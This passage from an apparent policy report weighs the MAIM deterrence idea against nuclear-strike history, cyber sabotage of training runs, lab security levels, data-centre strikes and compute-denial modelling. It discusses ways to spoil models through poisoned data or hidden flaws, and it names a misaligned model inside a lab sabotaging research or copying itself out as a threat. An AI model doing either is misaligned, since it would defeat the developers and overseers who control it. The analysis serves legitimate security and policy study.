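Iran cites the threat of attack as its reason for keeping inspectors out. The Business Times reports that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. This complicates the case for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Iran did accept strict inspections under a 2015 agreement, when it faced sanctions and possible attack, but it received sanctions relief in return. A state may be more willing to accept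 inspections when it is threatened and offered something in return than when it has already been attacked.

### When states attack and whether it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) statistically studied the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests differed widely. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to discourage attackers.

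Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps, about 2.8 times its standard error. This confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases, which depends on what governments have declassified and on what counts as serious consideration. The result about condemnation fits poorly with some individual decisions. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation. Because the targets had no nuclear weapons, the result about retaliation cannot show how a state would weigh the risk of a nuclear response.

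Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime attacks, Osirak and al-Kibar, so there is very little evidence for the peacetime result. Each target was at a single site and depended on foreign suppliers. France, for instance, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981.

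The same 2012 article predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, a year before the attack, which is consistent with the article's theory. The article also predicted that an attack would achieve little, because Iran's facilities were spread out, some might be secret, and its own experts could rebuild them. The bombing damaged the known plants more than this prediction suggests, but the uncertainty over Isfahan is close to the problem the article described.

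Past attacks delayed programmes most when they came long before a bomb was near, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally. A red line for AI has the same problem, because bombing a half-built data centre might delay a project more than interrupting recursive self-improvement, but would look more like aggression.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target programme is. A country with only a small programme may give up, whereas one that has mastered the technology may rebuild quickly and become more determined. Advanced programmes also have powerful people with an interest in continuing them. She offers this as a hypothesis, but if it holds for AI, the leading projects are the ones an attack is least likely to stop.

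### What applies to AI

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and ran fairly small, specialised state programmes. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, both nuclear powers, and belong mostly to companies that routinely build data centres. If an attacker destroyed a data centre, the company could move some work to other sites, rent computing power and order replacement chips. A specialised reactor is much harder to replace, especially if the foreign supplier refuses to help. The nearest equivalent in AI is a chip factory, but an attack on one would harm many countries at once.

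Fuhrmann's survey includes only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 war, and none came close. Attackers have usually chosen states that could not retaliate strongly, and Iraq and Syria did not retaliate directly against Israel for the raids of 1981 and 2007. Iran, however, fired missiles at Israel in 2025 and struck commercial data centres in the 2026 war. An overt strike on an American or Chinese AI project would carry much greater risks than any of these attacks, so covert sabotage like Stuxnet is a more plausible model for MAIM than the raid on Osirak.

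Iran's surviving uranium is the most valuable product of years of enrichment, yet it takes up little space and is easier to protect than the plant that made it. The same is true of an AI developer's model weights. After an attack, the developer would also keep its knowledge of algorithms, much as Iran kept its experienced engineers.

Backlash might take a different form in AI. Iraq could multiply its effort because it had not been trying very hard to build a bomb. The leading AI companies are already racing, so they may have less room to speed up, but an attack could persuade their government to fund the work, protect it and keep it secret. That would turn a commercial project into the national programme that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

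Short delays could still matter more in AI than they did in nuclear programmes. If a rival is only six months behind, delaying the leader by six months could let the rival catch up, whereas Robert Johnson thought even a delay of four or five years was too short to justify attacking China. The benefit disappears if the leader sabotages the rival in return. Abecassis says that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both kept making progress, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen even military strikes stop AI development in a game. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers believe about sabotage.

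Under MAIM, the expectation of attack is also supposed to discourage states from trying in the first place. The strike on Osirak did not deter Syria, which later built a reactor in secret, or Iran, which spread out its facilities and put some underground. INSS warns that Israel's enemies learned from the earlier raids and made their programmes harder to attack. Other governments may have decided against a weapons programme because they feared a strike, but such decisions leave little evidence, so the known cases probably understate how often the threat worked.

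## Cyber sabotage of AI projects

To sabotage an AI project covertly, a state has to break into the computers of a rich technology company and do damage that matters before anyone repairs it. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can do this well enough that missile strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary. MIRI expects cyberattacks to slow a project without stopping it. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run, so both views are inferences from how laboratories work and how well they protect themselves.

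### What an attack could damage

An attacker could interrupt a training run, or let it finish but spoil the resulting model. The time lost depends mostly on how long the damage goes unnoticed. A developer that saves its progress every day and notices a fault after two days loses about three days of training, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If it notices only when it tests the finished model, it may have to repeat a three-month run.

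Sabotage can also destroy a developer's trust in its own model. Engineers who discover an intruder have to work out what else the intruder changed, and they can't do that by reading through billions of weights. Altered training data raises the same doubt, because it can give a model flaws that appear only in certain situations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that need to withstand attacks by the most capable states, calls reliably detecting such data an open research problem. An army that suspected its model had hidden flaws might not dare to use it.

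OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how long it takes to restore confidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its training systems, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Nobody had sabotaged OpenAI, and it knew whose agents were responsible for the break-in. A laboratory that had to search for a foreign intruder might need more time.

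A government that wants to prevent a loss of control has a reason to avoid sabotage that puts hidden flaws in a model. The owner might not notice the flaws, or might run the model despite them, and the model could then be more dangerous than the one the saboteur feared.

Attacks on cooling or electricity would be much more obvious. Chips shut down when they overheat, so a short failure might stop work for hours or days, while an attack that broke large equipment could close a site until replacements arrived. Either would interrupt everything at the site, including services for ordinary customers. An attack on a power plant that also supplies a town would affect people with no connection to AI.

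### Why it might work

AI companies have made some basic security mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect the models they use internally, lists several. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview, a then-unannounced model, and later that month the source code of one of its products. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview. Using a model without permission is very different from altering its training, so these incidents do not show that sabotage would be easy. But an intelligence service has more money, more patience and better ways to recruit insiders than the group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview.

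Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which would also help a saboteur. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Even without faults, the quality of the finished model is hard to predict, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this unpredictability would provide cover for many attacks. A company might then blame a disappointing result on its own methods and abandon an idea that would have worked, which could set it back more than losing the run.

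The third advantage is deniability. A government that cannot prove who attacked its laboratory will find it harder to justify retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect some forms of cyber sabotage to cause little diplomatic trouble. But very few states have both the skill and the motive to sabotage a leading AI project. An American president who learned that someone had ruined a training run would immediately suspect China and might retaliate without proof.

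### Why it might only cause delay

Meta's experience also supports the opposite view. Despite all those interruptions, its chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because its software detected most failures and restarted training from saved progress. A system built to survive constant accidents will also survive many deliberate faults. MIRI thinks engineers could plausibly notice interference long before the run ended, because they track training so closely.

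A developer's chips may also come from different manufacturers and sit in data centres run by different organisations, so an attack that works at one site may fail at another. MIRI expects that staff would stop an attack on the hardware before it reached most of the chips, by turning off the power if necessary.

The developer would also keep its know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that methods are hard to protect from spies because they are scattered across code, documents and people. That scattering also makes them hard to destroy.

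Using a weakness in an attack makes it easier to find and repair. An earlier RAND study found that after someone discovers a secret software flaw, a median of five years passes before an outsider discovers it too. A state can therefore keep an unused way into a rival's systems for a long time, but each use increases the risk of losing it. If every successful attack delayed the victim by two weeks, as OpenAI's pause did, a state would need 13 attacks to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate, and would probably need several different weaknesses to carry them out.

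Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable. A campaign that wasted a fifth of a project's work would stretch a twelve-month project to fifteen months, and one that wasted a third would stretch it to eighteen. To cause such a delay, the attacker would have to stay inside the developer's systems for most of the project while the developer looked for the intruder. Barnett and Scher also note that a large pre-training run could be relatively easy to sabotage, whereas a small amount of further training on an existing model might be over before a rival noticed. A developer that already had a strong base model would therefore be harder to sabotage than one that still had to train one.

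On this evidence, cyber sabotage looks capable of costing a project weeks or months, and much less capable of guaranteeing that it fails.

### How well the laboratories are protected

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system can probably keep out.

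| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The world's most capable state hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attackers may spend years and up to $1 billion on it, using state infrastructure and access developed over decades. A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably make that kind of effort.

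RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, and its 2024 study left out sabotage. Theft and sabotage overlap as problems because both require access, but they sometimes call for opposite measures. RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, which helps against theft but could leave fewer backups after sabotage. The SL5 draft covers both threats, since its goals are to keep models and research intact and available as well as secret.

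Estimates of the leading laboratories' security levels are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3 in 2026, with some measures at Anthropic closer to SL4. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and the most advanced might be starting on SL4. Both estimates are personal judgements. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of the company's protections to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them.

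No one rates any leading laboratory at SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that this level of protection was not yet feasible for an internet-connected model, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Companies also hesitate to pay for better security if their competitors do not. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations by itself.

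Barnett and Scher observe that, under MAIM, laboratories would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so much that states could no longer watch and sabotage them. This corresponds to roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's security scale. The laboratories appear to be near the bottom of that range, which supports the claim that cyber sabotage is possible now.

AI laboratories may become harder to sabotage. The SL5 task force wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. SL5 is intended mainly for laboratories approaching fully automated AI research, which are also the projects that MAIM's supporters most want to keep vulnerable. The task force may miss its target, because construction and new hardware take years. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

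RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes simpler sites for running finished models securely, which companies could build today with proven technology. These sites would use fixed software and have little connection to the outside. That might suit a military user, but researchers who change their code every day would find it hard to work there.

### How AI changes the balance

AI systems are also becoming much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated cyberattacks. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, its 2026 findings confirmed that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were rapid advances in AI's ability to carry out attacks by itself, and the British government estimated that performance on benchmark tasks was doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified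 GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra did this against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI reported these results itself, and has restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users. The results do not show that Astra could sabotage a training run while a security team was trying to stop it.

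Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) finds that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. In one of its cases, recounted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in China used groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. If students can do what once took a professional team, a laboratory needs stronger security just to keep criminals out. That narrows the range of security levels that stop criminals but not states. It also gives a government accused of sabotage more people to blame.

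Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. A laboratory can search its own source code with its newest model before anyone outside can use that model. If AI finds in months what used to stay hidden for years, the secret flaws that intelligence services have collected will lose much of their value. But finding a flaw helps a defender only after it has installed the repair on every system, because an attacker may need just one that the defender missed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

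In the near term, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders, because most companies still rely on human-written software and patch it slowly. But a leading AI laboratory could have the advantage over its attackers. Under MAIM, a state that wants to sabotage the leader is usually behind in AI, so it would attack with a weaker model than the one defending the project, unless it had stolen the leader's. An intelligence recursion would widen that gap, so the laboratory would have the best defences when its rival most needed to break in.

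The leader's own AI could still weaken those defences. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself outside the laboratory. The more work a laboratory gives to AI agents, the more damage one compromised agent can do. Some of OpenAI's leaders did not notice the company's unauthorised message board for weeks.

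In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that better monitoring could create a dangerously unstable situation by making covert sabotage infeasible and leaving states with only the threat of missiles.

### Secrecy and signalling

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also value cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, but a single attack can hardly be both hidden and understood as a threat. If the victim mistakes the sabotage for a software fault, its government won't recognize the threat. If the attacker announces it, the government will understand the threat, but it will also know whom to retaliate against, and the engineers will know to look for the weakness.

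The ability to carry out cyber sabotage is hard to demonstrate before an attack. A country can test a missile in public without making the design less effective, but showing a rival how it would break into the rival's laboratory would help the rival block the attack. The rival may therefore underestimate the threat or believe a bluff.

A state could soften this conflict by claiming an attack privately, which would warn the other government without humiliating it publicly, though the victim would still look for the weakness. It could also reveal an old method and keep its better ones secret, but a rival that fixed the old weakness might think it was safe. An attack on cooling equipment would be visible and slow to repair, so it would send a clearer signal than a spoiled training run, but with a greater risk of retaliation.

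Better security would make it harder for a state to decide whether to reveal its access to a rival's laboratories as an early warning. A state with twenty ways in can reveal one and still have others, but a state with only one would want to save it for an emergency. As laboratories approach SL5, rivals would therefore have more reason to stay silent early in a project, when a warning would leave the most time for talks.

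## Physical attack on data centres, power supply and chip plants

A state that cannot hack a rival's computers can still attack the buildings that house them. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

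### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In a 3 March statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and interrupted their power supply, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage in some cases. Several server racks and cooling systems were also damaged. A drone could therefore stop a server without hitting it, by causing a fire, water damage or a loss of power.

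AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that its services can continue if one zone fails. This was not enough in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and Iran attacked again on 21 July (CNN, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026). In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and expected to have more news about Bahrain in early 2027. Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

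AWS advised its Bahrain customers in March to move to other regions, and most kept their data because they did so before the second zone failed. An AI developer with copies of its weights elsewhere would likewise keep its models but lose the chips.

The long outage is a poor guide to how fast a determined government could rebuild, because the war continued, Iran struck again in July, and Amazon could serve many of its customers from other regions. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

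Iran was also not trying to hold back American AI research. CNN describes the attacks as part of a strategy of answering military power with economic pain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and Iran justified the July attack by Amazon's work for US military intelligence. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that the United States used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response. (Whether such sites are lawful targets is a separate question.)

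The Gulf strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are hard to protect. They are weaker evidence that a state could or would attack a frontier training centre inside a nuclear power. The AWS sites were within range of cheap drones, in small countries without nuclear weapons, and a war had already started. A training centre in Texas is thousands of kilometres from China's forces, and a Chinese attack on it in peacetime might start a war between two nuclear powers.

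OpenAI and several partners are planning Stargate UAE, a campus on 7.3 square miles of desert in Abu Dhabi that is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. If companies trained frontier models there, a rival could attack a leading American project without striking American territory. According to Reuters, the UAE is now revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and may disperse the facilities or put some of them underground.

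### Sites, electricity and chips

The largest AI data centres in the United States now use close to a gigawatt each, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt site can run about 700,000 chips. Companies build on this scale because the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, and because one very large power connection is easier to arrange than many small ones. As a result, a few dozen sites may hold most of a country's AI compute.

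An attacker could also attack the power supply. Delaney's summary of MAIM includes energy infrastructure among the targets. This would stop the chips without destroying them, so the delay would last only until the owner restored the power or moved the chips. That could still take a long time, because manufacturers build the largest transformers to order. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, warns that even small shortages of transformer steel or copper can delay a data centre's completion by years. Some sites have their own gas turbines, which would make them less dependent on the grid.

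Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and also does much of the packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. Destroying its plants would not affect chips already installed, but it would cut off most new ones for years, because replacement plants are slow to build and need highly specialised machines from a few suppliers.

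### A model of what strikes would achieve

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post summarising a longer paper, estimates how much time an attacker could gain by destroying data centres, their power supply and chip plants. Delaney mentored the post's author, and Abecassis and Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, gave feedback.

The model starts with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and an estimate of the effective compute needed to train an AI that reaches it. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new method halves the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability, the developer's chips provide twice as much effective compute.

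A forecast of the world's chip supply then estimates total compute over time. Data from Epoch AI, a research institute, help show how it is divided among countries and sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, which the author lowers to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will partly close off chip imports, smuggling and remote rental. Another model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, links compute to software progress, since researchers need chips to run experiments and AI assistants. The author removes compute from the forecast and calculates how much later the defender reaches the milestone.

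| Class of strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centres | 50–90% of existing compute | Little delay |
| Minimal, against chip plants | Plants that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times as much delay at its peak, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both, in one campaign | Not much more delay at its peak, but still effective later in development |
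| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The largest effect, because few chips are made and most of those are destroyed |

Strikes on existing data centres achieve little because a growing industry adds more compute each year than the year before, so new chips soon outnumber the destroyed ones. Destroying chip plants would stop the defender replacing its chips, but this helps the attacker only if it acts early enough. By the time a government has good evidence that a rival's AI is dangerous, the rival may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

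In every scenario in the post, an attack during the last year of development delays superintelligence by no more than three years. The post's general estimate of the delay is about one to five years. It concludes that strikes on compute cannot hold off a state determined to continue.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and doubles that number every year. It needs 20 million for a dangerous project, so without an attack it would be ready in a year. A rival destroys 9 million of the chips, but the factories still deliver 10 million new ones over the next year. The country then has 11 million chips, more than before the attack, and it reaches 20 million about six months late.

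In general, the delay is T × log₂(1 + D/M), where T is the time the chip stock takes to double, D is the number of chips destroyed and M is the number the project needs. D cannot exceed M, because the attacker can destroy only chips that exist, and if more existed than the project needs, it would already be ready. A single attack on installed chips can therefore delay the project by at most one doubling time, here a year.

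The next table also includes attacks that cut all future deliveries by 90%. It compares a project that needs 20 million chips with one that needs 12 million and is about three months from being ready.

| Illustrative attack | Delay if the project is a year away | Delay if it is three months away |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys half the installed chips | 4 months | 6 months |
| Destroys 90% of the installed chips | 6 months | 10 months |
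| Cuts deliveries by 90% | 30 months | 16 months |
| Does both of the last two | 40 months | 40 months |

As the project gets closer to completion, destroying installed chips causes more delay and cutting deliveries causes less, because the project already has most of what it needs. The published model shows the same pattern for attacks on chip plants. The 40-month figures are probably too high because they assume that the plants never recover and that software never improves. If, each year, better software halved the number of chips the project needed, the 40 months would become 20.

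### Pooling the surviving chips

The defender can also make better use of its remaining chips. Before an attack, several companies share a country's compute, and each uses part of its share to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to the leading laboratory. The author assumes this laboratory receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and spends all of it on AI research and development.

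Suppose the leading laboratory has 20% of the country's compute before the attack. In the model, it spends 37% of its frontier compute on serving customers, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack destroys 90% of the country's compute. The laboratory receives nine-tenths of the remaining 10%, or 9% of the original total, so it has about 71% of the research compute it had before. If the attack had destroyed only half, the laboratory would have about 3.6 times as much research compute as before.

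The 20% figure is illustrative, but this explains why pooling nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike in the model. A weaker attack can even speed up the leading project. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, the US government might be alarmed enough to give one laboratory more chips than it would otherwise have had.

The assumption that the government could hand over nine-tenths of the surviving chips within a month of the attack favours the defender. In practice, pooling would be slower and less complete, because the companies that owned the chips would object and their customers would lose services that the economy depends on. The chips would also be of different types and spread across many smaller data centres, since the attacker would have aimed at the largest. They could still run large numbers of AI researchers in parallel, but would be less suited to training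 one very large model.

### Growth, software and the will to rebuild

In the model, the defender keeps building data centres on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The author acknowledges that an attack would frighten investors and insurers, and that the government might have to pay instead. The war in the Gulf has already had a similar effect on a smaller scale. CNN reports that the cost of insuring data centres is rising steeply and that some companies are reconsidering their projects. In the illustrative example, if an attack destroyed 90% of the chips and fear then halved deliveries, the delay would be about 15 months instead of six.

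Material shortages could also slow rebuilding. FPRI points out that production of several critical raw materials is concentrated in a few unstable or authoritarian countries, and a country replacing dozens of sites at once would need large amounts of all of them. It would also have less time to check its suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that compromised components could give the Chinese government hidden access to the most sensitive American data centres. A developer that rebuilt quickly might therefore recover its computing power but become easier to sabotage.

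Faster software progress would shorten the delay from an attack. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that effective compute would grow about a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automated research at an AI company. Destroying 90% of a developer's chips would cut its compute tenfold. If software progress continued at a constant rate of a million-fold per year, it would make up for that loss in two months.

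But improving the software requires the same chips that an attack destroys. If experiments need more and more compute as models improve, as Chan and colleagues think possible, losing most of the chips would also slow software progress, and the delay could be much longer than two months. The million-fold figure is one person's median guess, and the strike model's three-year limit also depends on a recursion that keeps accelerating. If software progress were slow, strikes would gain more time, but rivals would also have less reason to fear a recursion.

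The model also assumes that every strike destroys its target. In a real attack some strikes would miss, and a large site may have several separate halls and power connections, all of which the attacker would have to hit. The model therefore probably overstates the attacker's effectiveness.

The defender's will to continue matters even more, and it cannot be calculated from compute. After Israel's strikes, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret, while Syria never rebuilt its reactor. An attack might convince the public that AI was too dangerous to be worth a war, or convince the government that it was in a war it had to win. The author expects a major attack to push the victim towards pooling its compute and moving its projects into hardened sites under military control, which seems more likely if the victim already believed that its survival depended on AI. If the victim gave up instead, even a small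 attack might end the project. The model's delays therefore apply only to a defender that keeps going, and they do not show whether the prospect of delay would deter anyone.

### Why the United States and China have different options

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and thinks this corresponds to a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, China would have to destroy about 90% of American compute just to draw level, even if the United States did not retaliate.

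China would also find it much harder than the United States to reach its targets. The United States has long-range bombers, aircraft carriers, and bases in Japan and elsewhere in the region. China has many missiles that can reach Taiwan and American bases in the western Pacific, but few conventional weapons that can reach the continental United States. Its intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officers could mistake the launch of a conventional version for a nuclear attack.

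Chip plants in Taiwan are much closer to China, but attacking them would hurt China too. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that China still depends on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, some of them smuggled. An attack on TSMC would also be an attack on Taiwan, which could bring the United States into a war over much more than AI. A U.S. attack on China's chip plants would leave the main U.S. supplier untouched, although China could retaliate against Taiwan.

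The United States has less need to use force, because it can restrict chip exports to China. China could respond by limiting exports of rare earths and other critical materials, but according to the paper that presents the strike model, the United States could replace these more easily than China could replace advanced chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that a hostile state could also slow construction by using information operations to amplify local opposition to American data centres and to the power and water projects they need. Many residents already oppose these projects, so it would be hard to tell how much difference a foreign campaign made.

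The author estimates that a strike on AI compute would involve at least several dozen sites, including the chip plants. Rehman, Mazarr and Mueller had written of hundreds of AI-related targets. The United States would find it extremely hard to hit even several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country without starting a wider war, and the author considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible. But as long as the United States leads in AI, China has the stronger reason to attack.

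## Hiding, dispersing and hardening AI projects

A government that expects an attack on its AI project can shield the data centres, spread the work over many sites, or hide the project from rivals. Each of these measures slows the project, raises its cost or makes it less efficient, and MAIM's proponents would rather states did none of them.

### Buried and shielded sites

Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building deep underground would take three to five times as long, or six to ten years if an ordinary site takes two, and would bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

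Money is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2025, since Amazon alone is spending on that scale this year. The shelter may also be a small part of the cost. Larry Hall, whose Kansas firm sells bunkers, estimates that an underground shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and computers (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). At that price, ten would cost $2 billion, compared with $30 billion for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE.

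Hall expects an underground site to take a little over three years, much less time than Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But he has an interest in making bunkers sound practical, and most of his clients want smaller facilities. Nobody is publicly known to have built a frontier-scale training centre underground, so both estimates are largely guesses.

Cooling is a more basic problem because an underground site has to carry its heat to the surface, where the cooling equipment and power lines would remain exposed. An attack on this equipment could still shut down the site, but the chips would survive, and the owner could probably repair the cooling sooner than replace several hundred thousand chips.

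An underground site is also hard to enlarge. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. Faster chips and longer runs would provide some of this growth without a larger site, but a site designed six years in advance could easily be too small when it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals could sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

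The UAE is redesigning its main AI campus after Iran's attacks and may put facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The developers would build the first gigawatt as planned, except for some added protection. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the new plan was still not final in late October and that construction of the Gulf's large AI projects had generally continued.

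These defences would help against drones, but much less against a great power with faster missiles and more of them. The United States also needs bunkers less than China does, because few of China's conventional weapons can reach American data centres.

### Training across distant sites

Dispersal would force an attacker to hit more targets, but the sites would still have to work together. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. This is much harder over long distances. Epoch AI gives the example of training a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections. At 60 megabits per second, one full exchange of updates would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

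Developers can avoid most of this communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Waiting up to 500 steps between exchanges degrades the model only slightly and cuts communication up to 500-fold. The sites can also compress what they send. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way, used 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. In theory, the two savings together would reduce 5,000 years to less than a month. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

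The main disadvantage of training across several sites is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so combining them works less well than training a single model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that longer intervals between exchanges make this worse. In results that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training at one site to produce an equally good model.

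*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies have faster connections and far fewer sites to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across sites thousands of kilometres apart. Rahman describes these sites as 23 large data centres. Each would average more than 400 megawatts, so satellites could easily find them all. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they train this way.

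Spreading out a training run also helps it survive damage. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, presents a method that divides the chips into groups that do not wait for one another, so the rest keep training when one group fails. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group spent 40% of its time on useful work, even though it could continue without the failed chips. With the chips split into sixteen groups, the figure was 86%. The physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

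The method is meant for accidents, but it could also limit the damage from an attack. If a developer trained across eight equal sites and lost one, it would lose an eighth of its compute and could continue the run. It would need a backup for the central system that combines the sites' work, because an attacker could attack that system instead.

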